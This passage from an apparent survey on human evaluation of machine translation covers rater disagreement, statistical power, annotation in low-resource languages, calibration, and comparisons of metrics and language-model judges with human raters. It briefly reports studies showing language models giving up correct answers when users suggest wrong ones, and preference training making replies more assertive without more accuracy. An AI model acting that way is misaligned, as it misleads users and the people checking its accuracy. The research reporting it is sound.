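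In the experiments in the top three rows, all 21 comparisons came out the same way when repeated. In the bottom three, only 8 of 20 did, which is no better than chance. For the scientific definitions, the original raters had agreed on an error in 16%, 33% and 67% of the three systems' output. With the new raters, the figures were 57%, 51% and 54%, so the system that had clearly been best was now about level with the other two. Thomson, Reiter and colleagues (2025) point out that such conflicts can arise because the raters or texts are a different sample, or because somebody ran the experiment badly. When a study has only two raters, replacing them may be enough to change the result.

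Two panels of judges may rank sources of text in the same order but give them different scores. In the study of children's questions, which used a five-point scale, the second panel rated every source of questions 0.6 to 0.9 points lower than the first panel had. Its average for the questions written by people was 4.38, below the 4.71 that the first panel had given the best system. Comparing these two averages directly would suggest that the system wrote better questions than people, although both panels preferred the people's questions.

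Belz and colleagues also measure how much the scores themselves vary, using the standard deviation of the repeated scores as a percentage of their average, with a correction for small samples. They call anything up to about 10 good and anything above about 30 poor. By that scale, 8 of the 26 sets of results from 2023 to 2025 were good, 13 were in between and 5 were poor. Larger panels were mostly more consistent, and comparisons between systems were somewhat more consistent than direct scores. The two worst results were for counting tasks, such as counting contradicted facts, partly because the measure divides by the average. Two panels that find 0.2 and 0.4 errors per text look far less consistent than two that find 4.2 and 4.4, though both pairs differ by 0.2.

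### Crowdworkers, teachers and translators

Repeated ratings can conflict for many reasons, so studies that deliberately vary the raters are easier to interpret. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, had English teachers and workers from Amazon's crowdsourcing site rate stories by people and by the language model GPT-2. The teachers rated the human stories higher. The crowdworkers' ratings didn't distinguish the two, even though the researchers had screened the workers strictly. The workers distinguished them better when they saw a human story next to the machine's, which suggests that they had struggled partly because they had nothing to compare a story with.

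In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked untrained readers whether a person or a machine had written a story, news article or recipe. The readers were right 58% of the time for GPT-2 and 50% for the newer GPT-3, the same as guessing. Brief training raised accuracy on GPT-3 to 55% at best. Both models are now old, and text from current ones is presumably harder to spot. But identifying who wrote a text is a different task from judging its quality. A reader who can't tell that a machine wrote a recipe may still notice that it leaves out the oven temperature.

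In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators apply MQM to leading entries from WMT's 2020 translation contest, with the surrounding text in view. Their ranking of the systems differed substantially from the crowd's, and they clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. Some trained metrics agreed with the professionals more closely than the crowd did. MQM is more detailed than the crowd's procedure, but rater skill also contributed to the difference, since the professionals came closer to the MQM results even when both groups used a simple rating scale. As with the summaries in *SummEval*, how good a metric looked depended on which group's ratings it was tested against.

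### The dispute over human parity

In 2018, Hassan, Aue and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that their system had matched professional translators. Bilingual crowdworkers had scored single sentences, and the scores showed no significant difference between the system and the professionals. Within months, other researchers reassessed the same translations and found that the claim depended on how the evaluation was set up.

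Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, had professional translators compare the system's output with a human translation. Each translator judged some texts as single sentences and others as whole documents. For adequacy, they chose as follows:

| | Machine better | Tie | Human better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Whole documents | 37% | 11% | 52% |

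The translators' preference for the machine translation of single sentences wasn't statistically significant, but their preference for the human translation of whole documents was. For fluency, they preferred the human version in both cases. Context matters because some errors exist only between sentences. If a system gives the same app two different names in neighbouring sentences, each sentence can look fine alone, but a reader of the article will think there are two apps.

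Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, found another problem in the test set. Half of its Chinese sentences were translations from English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing and is easier for a machine to translate back into English. The human translations were better than the machine's on sentences originally written in Chinese. Professional translators also agreed with each other more than non-experts did, and distinguished human from machine output more clearly.

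Based on these results, Läubli, Castilho and colleagues recommended in 2020 using professional translators as raters, showing them whole documents, asking about fluency as well as adequacy, and testing on original texts. Not every claim of parity failed under stricter conditions. In the same year, Popel, Tomkova and colleagues compared their English-to-Czech system with a professional agency in *Transforming machine translation*. Raters who saw the context judged that the system conveyed the meaning of news articles better, but that the agency's translations were more fluent.

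### How many ratings a comparison needs

In the parity dispute, a finding of "no significant difference" can mean either that two translations are equally good or that the study was too small to separate them. Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2020), in *Statistical Power and Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, warned that low statistical power alone can lead to a claim of parity. The single-sentence comparison by Läubli and colleagues had 189 judgments that weren't ties. With that many, translators would have to prefer one side by about 60 to 40 for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the preference.

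The same calculation works for scores. Suppose that raters score two systems' translations of the same $n$ passages, and that $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two scores for a passage. The smallest true difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, is

$$d = (1.96 + 0.84)\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The translators in the study by Zouhar and colleagues give an idea of $s$. If two people's scores for an identical text differ by 20 points on average, the standard deviation of that difference is about 25. So if different people score the two systems, disagreement alone makes $s$ about 25 and $d$ about $70/\sqrt{n}$:

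| Passages | Smallest difference the study can usually detect |
|---|---|
| 50 | 9.9 points |
| 100 | 7.0 |
| 170 | 5.4 |
| 400 | 3.5 |
| 1,600 | 1.8 |

When Zouhar and colleagues showed three translations at once, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 83.2 and the next-best system 82.6. A study would need about 13,600 passages to detect a true gap of that size, but the median study in the survey of 2024–2025 papers rated 170 texts. Gaps are much easier to detect when the same person scores both systems, because that person's strictness affects both scores. Halving $s$ improves precision as much as rating four times as many passages.

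Small studies also exaggerate the differences they find. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) lists this among the field's recurring concerns. With 100 passages and $s$ at 25, a difference has to reach 4.9 points to be significant. If the true difference is 2 points, the study will usually miss it, and any significant difference it does find will be more than twice as large as the real one.

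### Errors that raters share

A larger sample reduces only the errors that differ from one rater to the next. If most raters make the same mistake, a study with 10,000 ratings will produce a precise but wrong result, and agreement between raters will still look high.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) had language models answer in tones that varied in assertiveness and asked crowdworkers to mark errors in the replies. The crowdworkers reported factual errors less often when the tone was assertive. The researchers then checked a sample more carefully themselves and found that the crowdworkers had missed many factual errors, especially in assertive replies. For example, "Mozart died in 1792" and "I believe Mozart died in 1792, but I may be misremembering" contain the same wrong date (he died in 1791), but a rater who doesn't know the date is more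 likely to look it up after reading the second reply.

The study also found that people's overall quality scores gave too little weight to factual accuracy. A metric trained on these scores would have the same bias, but its high correlation with human ratings would make it look reliable. The study offers preliminary evidence that training a model on human preferences makes its replies more assertive. If so, developers who train and test with the same kind of ratings could see scores rise because the model sounds more certain, even if it is no more accurate.

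### How much better raters and procedures can repair

Many of these failures come from cheap evaluation, and defenders of human evaluation can fairly say that doing it properly would fix them. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) provide good evidence for this in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*. They took English-to-Russian translations by seven leading systems and a human translator from WMT's 2024 contest. Native Russian speakers with advanced English rated them using ESA, the contest's own procedure. Thirteen professional translators, selected by tests and interviews, then rated them using a new procedure with more levels of error severity and separate scores for accuracy and fluency.

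| | Contest raters | In-house raters | Professional translators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per passage | 34 seconds | 2.5 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Errors marked per passage | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
| Major errors per passage | 0.22 | 1.68 | 1.74 |
| Groups of systems with clearly different scores | 2 | 6 | 7 |

The professionals marked about eight times as many major errors as the contest raters, so the extra errors they found weren't just minor ones. The difference between the first two columns is even more informative, because the scoring procedure was the same. Skill can't explain all of that difference, though, because the in-house raters saw all eight translations together, while standard ESA shows one at a time. The in-house raters also had guidelines with examples of typical errors in Russian.

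Popov and colleagues report that the professionals found 90% of the errors that contest raters had marked. This figure is inflated because they scored a passage as 100% whenever the contest raters had marked nothing in it, and those raters marked so few errors that there must have been many such passages.

Parity is still hard to settle because the best system led on accuracy and the human translator on fluency. The professionals gave the system 83.7 for accuracy and the human 80.8, but for fluency they gave the human 87.1 and the system 84.1. Popel and colleagues had found the same pattern for Czech. Averaging the two scores put the human first by less than a tenth of a point, so the verdict depends on how much weight fluency gets. Most of the researchers work at Yandex, whose system took part, but it came fifth of eight in both the contest raters' scores and the professionals'.

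The study doesn't establish that professionals agree with each other, because only one of them rated each passage. Three in-house raters later scored every passage, and on average only 59% of the errors one rater marked overlapped with another's. Careful raters seem to be much better at separating systems but still often disagree about particular errors. They are also expensive. At the median pace, the 3,976 ratings would take the professionals about 418 hours and the contest raters 38. The professionals earned twice the in-house raters' hourly wage, and each of their ratings cost roughly five times as much.

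Changing the procedure costs less but fixes fewer problems. When Zouhar and colleagues showed raters three translations at once instead of one, the average time per passage fell from 78 to 54 seconds, and the difference between two raters' scores fell from 20 to 17 points. The difference between a rater's own two scores didn't improve (9.7 points before, 10.5 after). In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), raters reviewed existing error marks, their own or someone else's, and this second pass improved the ratings even when the raters were experts. Neither method would do much to reduce a bias that all the raters share.

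These ideas have spread to WMT's 2026 campaign, whose organisers planned to have annotators compare several systems' translations. They released the results in August and September. Kanojia and colleagues, who had entered their substitute references as a system, analysed the release, which contains 102,060 annotated items and 561,481 marked error spans across 48 systems. In the 16 language pairs they studied, 383 annotators had rated their references. None supplied more than 3.8% of the annotations, so no single annotator could dominate the overall result.

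In the data, 19.2% of the combinations of passage and system were rated more than once, and the rest were rated once. This is a reasonable way to spend the money when ranking systems, because rating a new passage usually adds more information than rating an old one again. But it is a weakness when judging whether a particular translation is good or testing a metric on single passages. Raters are 17 to 20 points apart, so a single score of 70 could easily have been 50 or 90. Researchers could calculate agreement from the repeated ratings, but Kanojia and colleagues averaged them and do not report agreement.

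They found that the ranking changes with how the scores are averaged. Their own entry came 13th of 44 when every passage counted equally and 20th when every document did. It did worst on spoken documents, which make up a fifth of its passages but two thirds of its documents because each is a single passage. Machine translations that people had edited came eighth by passage and second by document. Better training for raters wouldn't settle which ranking is right, because both use the same ratings.

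## Reports from low-resource languages: cost, recruitment and agreement

Comparing five systems on 200 texts, with three people rating every output, requires 5 × 200 × 3 = 3,000 ratings. At a minute each, that is 50 hours of work per language. A minute is optimistic, since WMT's Japanese annotators averaged 89 seconds, which would bring the total to 74 hours. At the pace of the professional translators in the study by Popov and colleagues, the job would take 315 hours.

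The wages may still be affordable. To collect ratings of translations into 13 African languages, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SSA-COMET*, paid each rater about $590 for 3,300 ratings, or 18 cents a rating. They also paid $700 per language for reference translations of 1,500 sentences. At 18 cents each, 3,000 ratings cost about $540 per language, or $5,400 for ten languages. A rater who takes one minute per rating earns about $10.70 an hour, and one who takes two minutes earns about $5.40. A team can reduce the number of ratings by choosing its texts well or having a program score some of them, but it still needs some qualified people, and in many languages recruiting them is harder than finding the money to pay them.

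### Finding raters

For *Crosslingual Optimized Metric for Translation Assessment of Indian Languages* (2025), Ahsan, Mujadia and colleagues collected about a million ratings from 275 people in four weeks, but recruitment was uneven across languages. They wanted at least 15 raters for each of 22 language pairs. Applicants took a ten-question reading test in the source language, English or Hindi, and needed six correct answers to pass. For English to Punjabi, 12 of 24 passed. For Hindi to Tamil, only six people took the test and two passed. That pair received 44 ratings, while three other pairs received more than 66,000 each.

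Tamil has tens of millions of speakers, and 27 people qualified to rate translations from English into Tamil, but people who read both Hindi and Tamil well were scarce. Raters who know only the target language are easier to find, and they can compare a translation with a reference text instead of the source. This works only if the reference is good, and Ahsan and colleagues note that references in low-resource languages are often poor.

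African projects have also had trouble recruiting raters. Wang, Adelani and colleagues (2023), in *AfriMTE and AfriCOMET*, could not find raters for all the language pairs they started with, and finished with 13.

Two earlier Indian projects show how much the kind of rating affects the number a team can collect. *IndicMT Eval* (Sai, Dixit and colleagues, 2022) reports 7,000 detailed error annotations for five languages and seven translation systems, or 200 per system in each language. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) reports 90,000 human evaluations of 30 language models in ten Indian languages, or 9,000 per language. Its raters compared two answers or scored one, which is much quicker than marking every error. Two of the *PARIKSHA* researchers also work at Karya, an Indian organisation that pays people for digital work in their own languages, and this probably made recruitment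 easier.

### Dialects, spelling and guidelines in English

A qualified native speaker can still be the wrong person to rate a particular text. *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies* (Sinanta, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can write in languages that hardly appear in their training data. Each prompt supplied 300 words from a dictionary and three example texts by a native speaker. The test covered six Southeast Asian languages, including Hitu, a small language of Indonesia's Maluku Islands with a dictionary of only 1,347 words. Two native speakers per language, paid above the regional minimum wage, rated the fluency of 810 texts from 1 to 5.

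In Javanese, the dictionary seemed to make the writing worse. Five-word sentences averaged 3.74 with dictionary words and 4.27 with examples alone. The dictionary mostly records the Javanese of Yogyakarta, while the annotator speaks the Arekan dialect of East Java, so some of the unfamiliar words were correct Javanese from another region. A fluency score of 3 doesn't distinguish a clumsy sentence from one in another dialect, and the researchers could only discover the problem by talking to the annotators.

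Unsettled spelling causes similar disagreements. In standard Yoruba, *ọkọ* means "husband" and *ọkọ̀* means "vehicle", but many people type both as *oko*. If two raters are told to mark spelling errors, one might mark every missing accent and dot, and the other might not notice they are missing because most messages on their phone leave them out. A team can avoid this by deciding in advance which spellings to accept, but that requires someone who knows how people write the language.

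Guidelines in English add another difficulty. Sinanta and colleagues used the same five English examples for all six languages. Their example of a text that deserves 2 out of 5 is "She go market yesterday buy apples for she family." Its faults are mostly missing verb endings, missing articles and a wrong form of "she". Indonesian and Vietnamese verbs don't change with the subject or the tense, and neither language needs a word for "the", so raters had to guess what an equally bad sentence would be in their own language, and two raters could easily guess differently. Having a native speaker write five examples per language would take an hour or two, much less time than rating 810 texts twice.

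### Simpler guidelines and entry tests

Wang and colleagues simplified the rating task. They had planned to use MQM, but while training raters they found that people without professional experience struggled with its many categories. Their version has four kinds of adequacy error (addition, omission, mistranslation and untranslated text). Raters highlight the errors and then give a score from 0 to 100, with descriptions at 0, 34, 67 and 100. They judge fluency separately, without seeing the source, and mark unintelligible passages and errors of grammar, spelling and typography. Every text had at least two raters, all native speakers with a degree. The raters each practised on 20 examples, then met to discuss their differences.

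The correlation between raters was 0.797 for adequacy and 0.748 for fluency. As with the ITEM ratings of six Indian languages, these figures probably overstate agreement, because Wang and colleagues first removed every text on which the scores differed by more than 34 points.

Raters gave lower scores to translations in which they had marked more adequacy errors, with a rank correlation of -0.79. This is some evidence that they understood the simpler guidelines, but raters who have just highlighted several errors are unlikely to give a high score under any scheme. Showing that the simplification helped would require a second group to rate the same translations using full MQM.

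Li and colleagues kept these guidelines, for adequacy only, and added an entry test of 22 translations. Two of the 22 were repeats, which candidates had to score within five points of their first score. The researchers also checked for contradictions, such as a score below 80 with no error marked or a score of 100 with an error marked. For each language they hired the best two candidates, whose scores also had to be within 20 points of each other on more than 80% of the test. The two then divided 6,300 translations between them, but both rated 300 of these so that the researchers could measure agreement.

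The test probably removed people who were careless or had misread the instructions. Requiring the two to agree is more doubtful, since it favours pairs with the same habits over pairs who are both good. It also did not guarantee agreement once the real work began.

### Agreement by language

Here are correlations between the two raters in both projects. The left half lists the three highest and three lowest of the 13 African languages, and the right half lists all six Southeast Asian ones.

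| Adequacy of translations (Li and colleagues) | Pearson | Fluency of generated text (Sinanta and colleagues) | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 0.76 | Acehnese | 0.77 |
| Kikuyu | 0.74 | Minangkabau | 0.75 |
| Luo | 0.74 | Indonesian | 0.56 |
| Lingala | 0.40 | Vietnamese | 0.55 |
| Igbo | 0.31 | Hitu | 0.47 |
| Zulu | 0.25 | Javanese | 0.37 |

Agreement was not worst in the languages with the least digital text. Twi, Kikuyu and Luo have less of it than Zulu, and Acehnese has far less than Indonesian.

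The quality of the texts could explain much of this. Suppose every rater's scores scatter around a translation's true quality with a standard deviation of 10 points. If true quality varies across translations with a standard deviation of 17 points, the correlation between two raters is 17²/(17² + 10²) = 0.74. If nearly all the translations are good and their quality varies by only 6 points, the correlation falls to 6²/(6² + 10²) = 0.26, even though the raters are just as careful. Li and colleagues report that systems generally scored well in Zulu and much worse in Kikuyu, so the low figure for Zulu may reflect the translations more than the raters. Similarly, average scores in Indonesian ranged from 4.76 to 4.99 out of 5, and the rank correlation between the two raters was only 0.24. Publishing the average difference in points between raters alongside the correlation would help readers tell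 uniformly good texts from careless rating.

In Hitu, by contrast, easy cases should have raised the correlation between the two raters. When models got no dictionary words or examples, 84% of the words they wrote weren't in the Hitu dictionary, and the guidelines told raters to give 1 to any refusal or text in another language. Raters would rarely disagree about those outputs, so a correlation of 0.47 suggests that they disagreed quite a lot about actual Hitu sentences. Giving models dictionary words still raised the average score for five-word sentences from 2.28 to 3.39, too large a gain to be random scatter over 90 texts per method. But with only two raters, it is much less certain how other Hitu speakers would score the same sentences.

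Li and colleagues treated low agreement as a sign of poor data and left Zulu, Igbo and Lingala out of their test sets. After further filtering, they kept only 1,905 Zulu ratings and 1,501 Igbo ratings for training. Excluding languages for low agreement is cautious, but if the low correlations came from uniformly good translations, the rule excludes languages because systems translate into them well.

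Another of their filters is harder to defend. It removed translations that people scored in the top fifth but chrF scored in the bottom fifth, and the reverse. Some of those ratings were surely mistakes, but others must have been for good translations worded differently from the reference, or for near copies of it with one serious error. Overlap metrics fail in these cases, so removing them makes chrF look more accurate than it is when researchers test it on the remaining ratings.

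### Calibration and control items

Comparing translation quality across languages is harder than comparing systems within one language. If Luo translations average 3.2 out of 5 and Zulu ones 3.9, the Luo translations may be worse or the Luo raters may be stricter. *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (2022) proposed a five-point scale called XSTS and a shared calibration set. XSTS focuses on whether the translation keeps the meaning, because people's expectations about style differ so much. Raters also score the calibration set, and researchers use those scores to correct for differences in strictness. Meta used both methods in its project to translate 200 languages, described in *No Language Left Behind* (2022).

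In a simple version, suppose the Luo raters average 3.0 on the calibration set, the Zulu raters average 4.0, and everyone together averages 3.5. The correction adds 0.5 to the Luo scores and subtracts 0.5 from the Zulu scores. If the Luo translations averaged 3.2 and the Zulu translations 3.9, the corrected averages are 3.7 and 3.4, so the Luo translations now look better. The correction depends mainly on the assumption that raters are equally strict on the calibration set and on their own language. Both groups must be able to read the calibration set, so it might consist of pairs of English sentences, but a rater may be lenient about English and strict about Luo.

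*Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs*, which proposed XSTS, reports more consistent assessments in studies of up to 14 language pairs. XSTS scores meaning, so it gives little weight to unnatural or impolite wording. *No Language Left Behind*, which uses XSTS, takes the majority score for each sentence, so scores of 5, 5 and 1 become 5, even if the third rater was the only one to notice a missing "not".

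Most other projects, including those of Wang, Li and Ahsan and their colleagues, correct for strictness by converting scores to z-scores using each rater's average and standard deviation. *XQ-MEval* applied the same conversion to languages. This adjustment by rater works within a language if the raters saw texts of similar quality. Between languages, it removes any difference in quality, which a developer wants to know about, because a Kikuyu rater who averages 40 and a Zulu rater who averages 85 both end up with an average of zero.

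Calibration can't help with people who rate carelessly, so Ahsan and colleagues also planted control items. Every batch of 44 translations included a good one, a bad one and a repeat of each. They then ran two statistical tests on each rater:

| Test | Question | Raters who failed | Ratings removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Do first and second scores for a bad translation differ on average? | 8 | 4.7% |
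| Discernment | Do good translations score differently from bad ones? | 84 | 14.6% |

The consistency test can miss inconsistent raters because positive and negative differences cancel out. A rater who gives one translation 90 and then 50, and another 50 and then 90, has an average difference of zero and passes. Most people who score at random would also pass. The discernment test does fail random scorers, but it also fails anyone who rated too few control items for a difference to be significant. Most of the 84 had done little rating, and only 21 had supplied more than 3,000 ratings.

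The total loss was still small compared with WMT's crowdsourced ratings, of which organisers have sometimes discarded up to 60%. Better selection probably explains part of the difference. But Ahsan and colleagues had to exempt raters of Kashmiri, Sindhi and Dogri from the discernment test, because even the supposedly good translations were so poor that a careful reader might not rate them above the bad ones. These languages have the least digital text of any in the study, and careless raters are also hardest to replace in them. The test might work for these languages if it used only checked human translations as the good items.

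### Communities, coordinators and independence

Many African projects recruit through Masakhane, a network of researchers and speakers who work on African languages. In *AfrIFact*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) had annotators in ten African languages judge whether a passage supports a claim, refutes it or doesn't settle it. They recruited three native speakers per language through an African AI community, preferring linguists, and appointed an experienced native speaker to coordinate each group. Annotators signed contracts, received training and did trial tasks that the coordinator checked.

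Chance-corrected agreement was high, ranging from 0.67 for refuted claims in Igbo to 0.99 for refuted claims in Shona. However, checking a claim against a passage is easier than scoring fluency, and every group had a coordinator, so we can't tell from these figures how much the coordinators contributed. A coordinator has the clear advantage of being able to settle questions of spelling and dialect before three annotators answer them differently, but the annotators then share the coordinator's preferences. As with AFRIGUARD's almost unanimous labels, other speakers might agree with the group less closely than its members agree with each other.

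The pool of experienced people is also small. Three of the 30 annotators and translators whom Azime and colleagues thank by name also co-wrote *AfriMTE and AfriCOMET*, which has 58 authors, and the two papers have three authors in common. People who care about their language are likely to rate carefully, but colleagues may have discussed the same examples for years and may know whose system produced a text. Hiding the systems' names from raters is an easy precaution. Recruiting one rater from outside the network, even for a sample of 100 texts, would help show whether the group's judgments differ from those of outsiders.

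Raters can also be authors of the study. *AfriSyCo* (Awuni, Gyening and Owusu, 2026) tested whether language models give up a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one. The test needed follow-up messages in six African languages, and two native speakers per language reviewed six messages each. The reviewers were unpaid, and one of the two Twi reviewers was an author.

Wording had a large effect. In Twi, paraphrasing one message cut the rate at which one model accepted the wrong answer from 71% to 4%. Reviewers often differed on what needed changing, though they made the same decision, to accept or revise, on 29 of the 36 messages (kappa 0.59). In Yoruba they agreed on only two of six, against 27 of 30 in the other languages. With six messages, the true rate of agreement for Yoruba could be anywhere from about 4% to 78%, so this is no evidence that Yoruba reviewers are less reliable.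 The disagreements were about real problems, such as unnatural words and how certain a message sounded, and the team resolved them before running the experiment.

Six messages are a small favour to ask of a volunteer, but a project that relies on volunteers for the 3,000 ratings budgeted at the start of this section will mostly recruit people who can spare a week. An author who reviews messages has a reason to accept them, because rejecting one delays their own experiment. Awuni and colleagues disclosed both practices, so readers can take them into account.

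### What multilingual benchmarks disclose

Such disclosure is unusual. Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, examined 51 multilingual benchmarks, which are collections of test material for language models. Between them the benchmarks contain 242 data sets in 219 languages. A language model extracted the details from each paper, and the researchers checked them by hand. Only eight benchmarks describe their annotators' background, such as where they come from or how much education they have, and only 17 say what they paid. (The audit's figures for languages that appear in a single data set conflict: it gives 48 of 219, which is 22%, but states the share as 36% and 37%.)

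The researchers also counted every pairing of a data set with a language. Of these pairings, 56% use material translated from English, 36% use material that native speakers wrote in the language, and 8% use partly adapted material. Translation is cheap because one set of English questions can serve dozens of languages, but it limits the errors raters can notice. Someone who reads a Hausa translation of an English encyclopedia article can spot a wrong word or an awkward sentence, but the article may never mention a Nigerian wedding, a greeting to an elder or anything else that a system could get culturally wrong. Li and colleagues compromised by choosing news articles about African countries from a site with volunteer translators, though their raters judged only whether the translations kept the meaning.

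Uppadhyay and colleagues found that the benchmarks with the most local content tend to cover the fewest languages, and that those that describe their annotation in detail tend to have more local content. Describing the annotators adds almost no expense once a team has hired them. For languages with several varieties, it would also help to report which variety each rater speaks and which one the texts are in. Without this information, a reader who sees a low fluency score for Javanese can't tell whether the system writes badly or the rater speaks a different variety.

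## Comparisons of trained metrics and language-model judges with human raters

Many teams can't find or pay enough raters, so they use programs that imitate them. COMET-22, a widely used trained metric, feeds the source, the translation and a reference into a neural network, which turns each text into a list of numbers and computes one score from the lists. Its developers trained it mainly on human ratings from WMT's 2017 to 2019 contests. Training adjusts the network to make the total squared error

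$$\sum_i (f_i - h_i)^2$$

as small as possible, where $f_i$ is the predicted score of translation $i$ and $h_i$ is the human one. COMETKiwi is a similar metric that never sees a reference.

A language-model judge receives a prompt containing the source, the translation and an instruction to write a score. In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) had GPT-5.4 score each passage without listing errors or explaining its scores. Scoring the data for WMT's 2026 metric contest took 68 million tokens (word pieces) of input and 11 million of output. TransRubric, the judge in *Hy-MT3*, first lists each error with its type and severity, then gives a score from 0 to 100. Other judges compare translations. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) prompts the model to choose the more accurate of two translations and to ignore which one is labeled A.

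### The WMT metric contests of 2025 and 2026

Both contests measured system-level performance with soft pairwise accuracy. For each pair of systems, a significance test produces one p-value from the human scores, $p^H$, and another from the metric's scores, $p^A$. The metric earns

$$1 - |p^H - p^A|$$

for that pair, and the result is the average over all pairs. If the p-values are 0.02 and 0.32, the metric earns 0.70. At segment level, the 2025 contest counted how often a metric and a human rater put two translations of the same passage in the same order, including ties. The 2026 contest used a correlation between score differences instead.

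| Metric | 2025 system | 2025 segment | 2026 system | 2026 segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model as judge (GPT-4.1, then GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0.849 | 0.489 | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| spBLEU | 0.784 | 0.551 | 0.885 | 0.566 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.543 | | |
| BERTScore | 0.770 | 0.553 | 0.858 | 0.496 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| COMETKiwi | 0.526 | 0.484 | 0.724 | 0.426 |

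The 2025 figures are averages over the 14 language pairs with references. The 2026 figures cover eight priority pairs. They come from *Hy-MT3*, which reprints part of the organisers' results and includes spBLEU but not plain BLEU.

In 2025, GPT-4.1 was the best judge of whole systems, but on single passages YiSi-1 (which compares word meanings with the reference), chrF and BERTScore took the top three places. If metrics with no significant difference share a place, chrF came second overall, BLEU fifth and COMET-22 eighth. Lavie calls this surprising and suggests possible causes: the organisers had chosen difficult texts, the passages were long, there were fewer of them per language, and the languages were more varied than before. Ties may also have lowered the judges' results, since a model that gives many translations the same round number can't rank them.

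The organisers also entered two metrics with deliberately restricted input. One uses only the source, so it can't distinguish a good translation from a bad one, yet it scored 0.509 at system level, barely below COMETKiwi's 0.526. The other uses only the translation. At segment level it scored 0.494, slightly above GPT-4.1 and far above Claude 4, which scored 0.352. A metric can't determine whether a fluent sentence is a mistranslation without the source, so a segment-level score of about 0.5 in that contest is weak evidence that a metric can find such errors.

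By 2026, language-model judges led at both levels. Gemini 3.6 Flash, used as a judge, scored 0.924 for systems and 0.736 for passages. In the reprinted results, chrF's average over the two levels (0.746) was still higher than COMET-22's (0.736) and spBLEU's (0.725), but well below the leading judges' 0.83. Better models probably explain part of the change, because an entry that used the older Llama 3.3 as its judge scored only 0.510 on passages, less than chrF. But the segment-level measure and the human ratings had also changed, and annotators now saw several translations of a passage together, so these figures don't show how much the judges improved in a year.

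The references were also different. According to WMT (2026), the new ones came from people editing machine translations or from programs that generated and selected translations. Editing could favour a system whose output resembles the translation the editor started from. The organisers dropped English to Korean from the metric contest because they couldn't get human ratings for it.

Averages also hide problems in particular languages. Lavie reports that test sets built to expose weaknesses showed poor correlation with human judgements in low-resource languages, as well as gender bias and high scores for fluent text unrelated to the source.

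### Have metrics caught up with human raters?

Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025), in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, ranked metrics and human raters together by their agreement with other human ratings. The best metrics often ranked as high as the human raters, or higher, but the researchers advised caution about claiming parity.

*Hy-MT3*, from Tencent, reports a similar comparison for translation between Chinese and English in both directions. Ten professional annotators who had majored in English each scored 651 translations, three for each of 217 source texts. Translation experts then revised the ten sets of scores and averaged them to make the gold standard. The three translations of each text form three pairs, 651 in all. The developers checked how often each annotator and TransRubric preferred the same translation in a pair as the gold standard.

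| | Pairs in the gold order |
|---|---|
| Best three annotators | 61.3%, 60.4%, 60.1% |
| TransRubric | 59.9% |
| Average annotator | 54.7% |

TransRubric came fourth of 11. It was only nine pairs behind the best annotator, a gap that could easily be chance. The test also gave the annotators an advantage, because their scores had gone into the gold standard. But even the best annotator disagreed with that standard on 39% of pairs, so many of the translations must have been close in quality or the ratings must have been noisy. The judge may also have had an advantage, because it scored every translation ten times and each person did so once, but *Hy-MT3* doesn't say whether the 59.9% comes from one run or an average.

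The developers also describe the judge as far more consistent than people. The ten annotators' scores for a translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points, compared with 3.3 for the judge's ten runs. This compares ten different people with one program repeated ten times. A fairer comparison would have one person score each translation ten times, since the translators who rated duplicates in the Contrastive ESA study were about twice as consistent with themselves as with each other. Consistency also doesn't show that a judge is useful, because one that gave every translation 80 would have a standard deviation of zero.

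Beating human raters is easiest when the ratings are poor. Suppose that two raters' scores have a correlation of $\rho$ and that their errors are independent. Each rater's correlation with true quality is then $\sqrt{\rho}$. A metric whose correlation with true quality is $q$ will have a correlation of $q\sqrt{\rho}$ with one rater's scores, so it predicts them better than the other rater does whenever

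$$q > \sqrt{\rho}$$

Every metric looks closer to human performance when raters are less consistent. For the least consistent ratings in ITEM, the test set for six Indian languages, $\rho$ was 0.40, so a metric would need a correlation of only 0.63 with true quality to "beat" a person. For the most consistent ratings, $\rho$ was 0.86, and a metric would need a correlation of 0.93.

Mistakes that raters share make the comparison even more misleading. In the English-to-Russian study by Popov and colleagues, professionals marked about seven times as many errors per passage as the contest's raters had. Suppose a translation has four serious errors, but most contest raters notice only one, and they give it 85 on average. A metric trained on such ratings might predict 84, while a professional who finds all four errors gives it 50. The metric's score is closer to the contest score even though the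 professional assessed the translation correctly.

A metric that outperforms a human rater in one of these comparisons, as NIST outperformed the typical expert on wind forecasts, can save a team from paying for another rater of the same kind, but the panel is still the standard. People are also still clearly better at some parts of evaluation. In the 2025 contest, Lavie found that programs were much worse than people at marking where a translation is wrong and how serious the error is.

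### Languages with little human data

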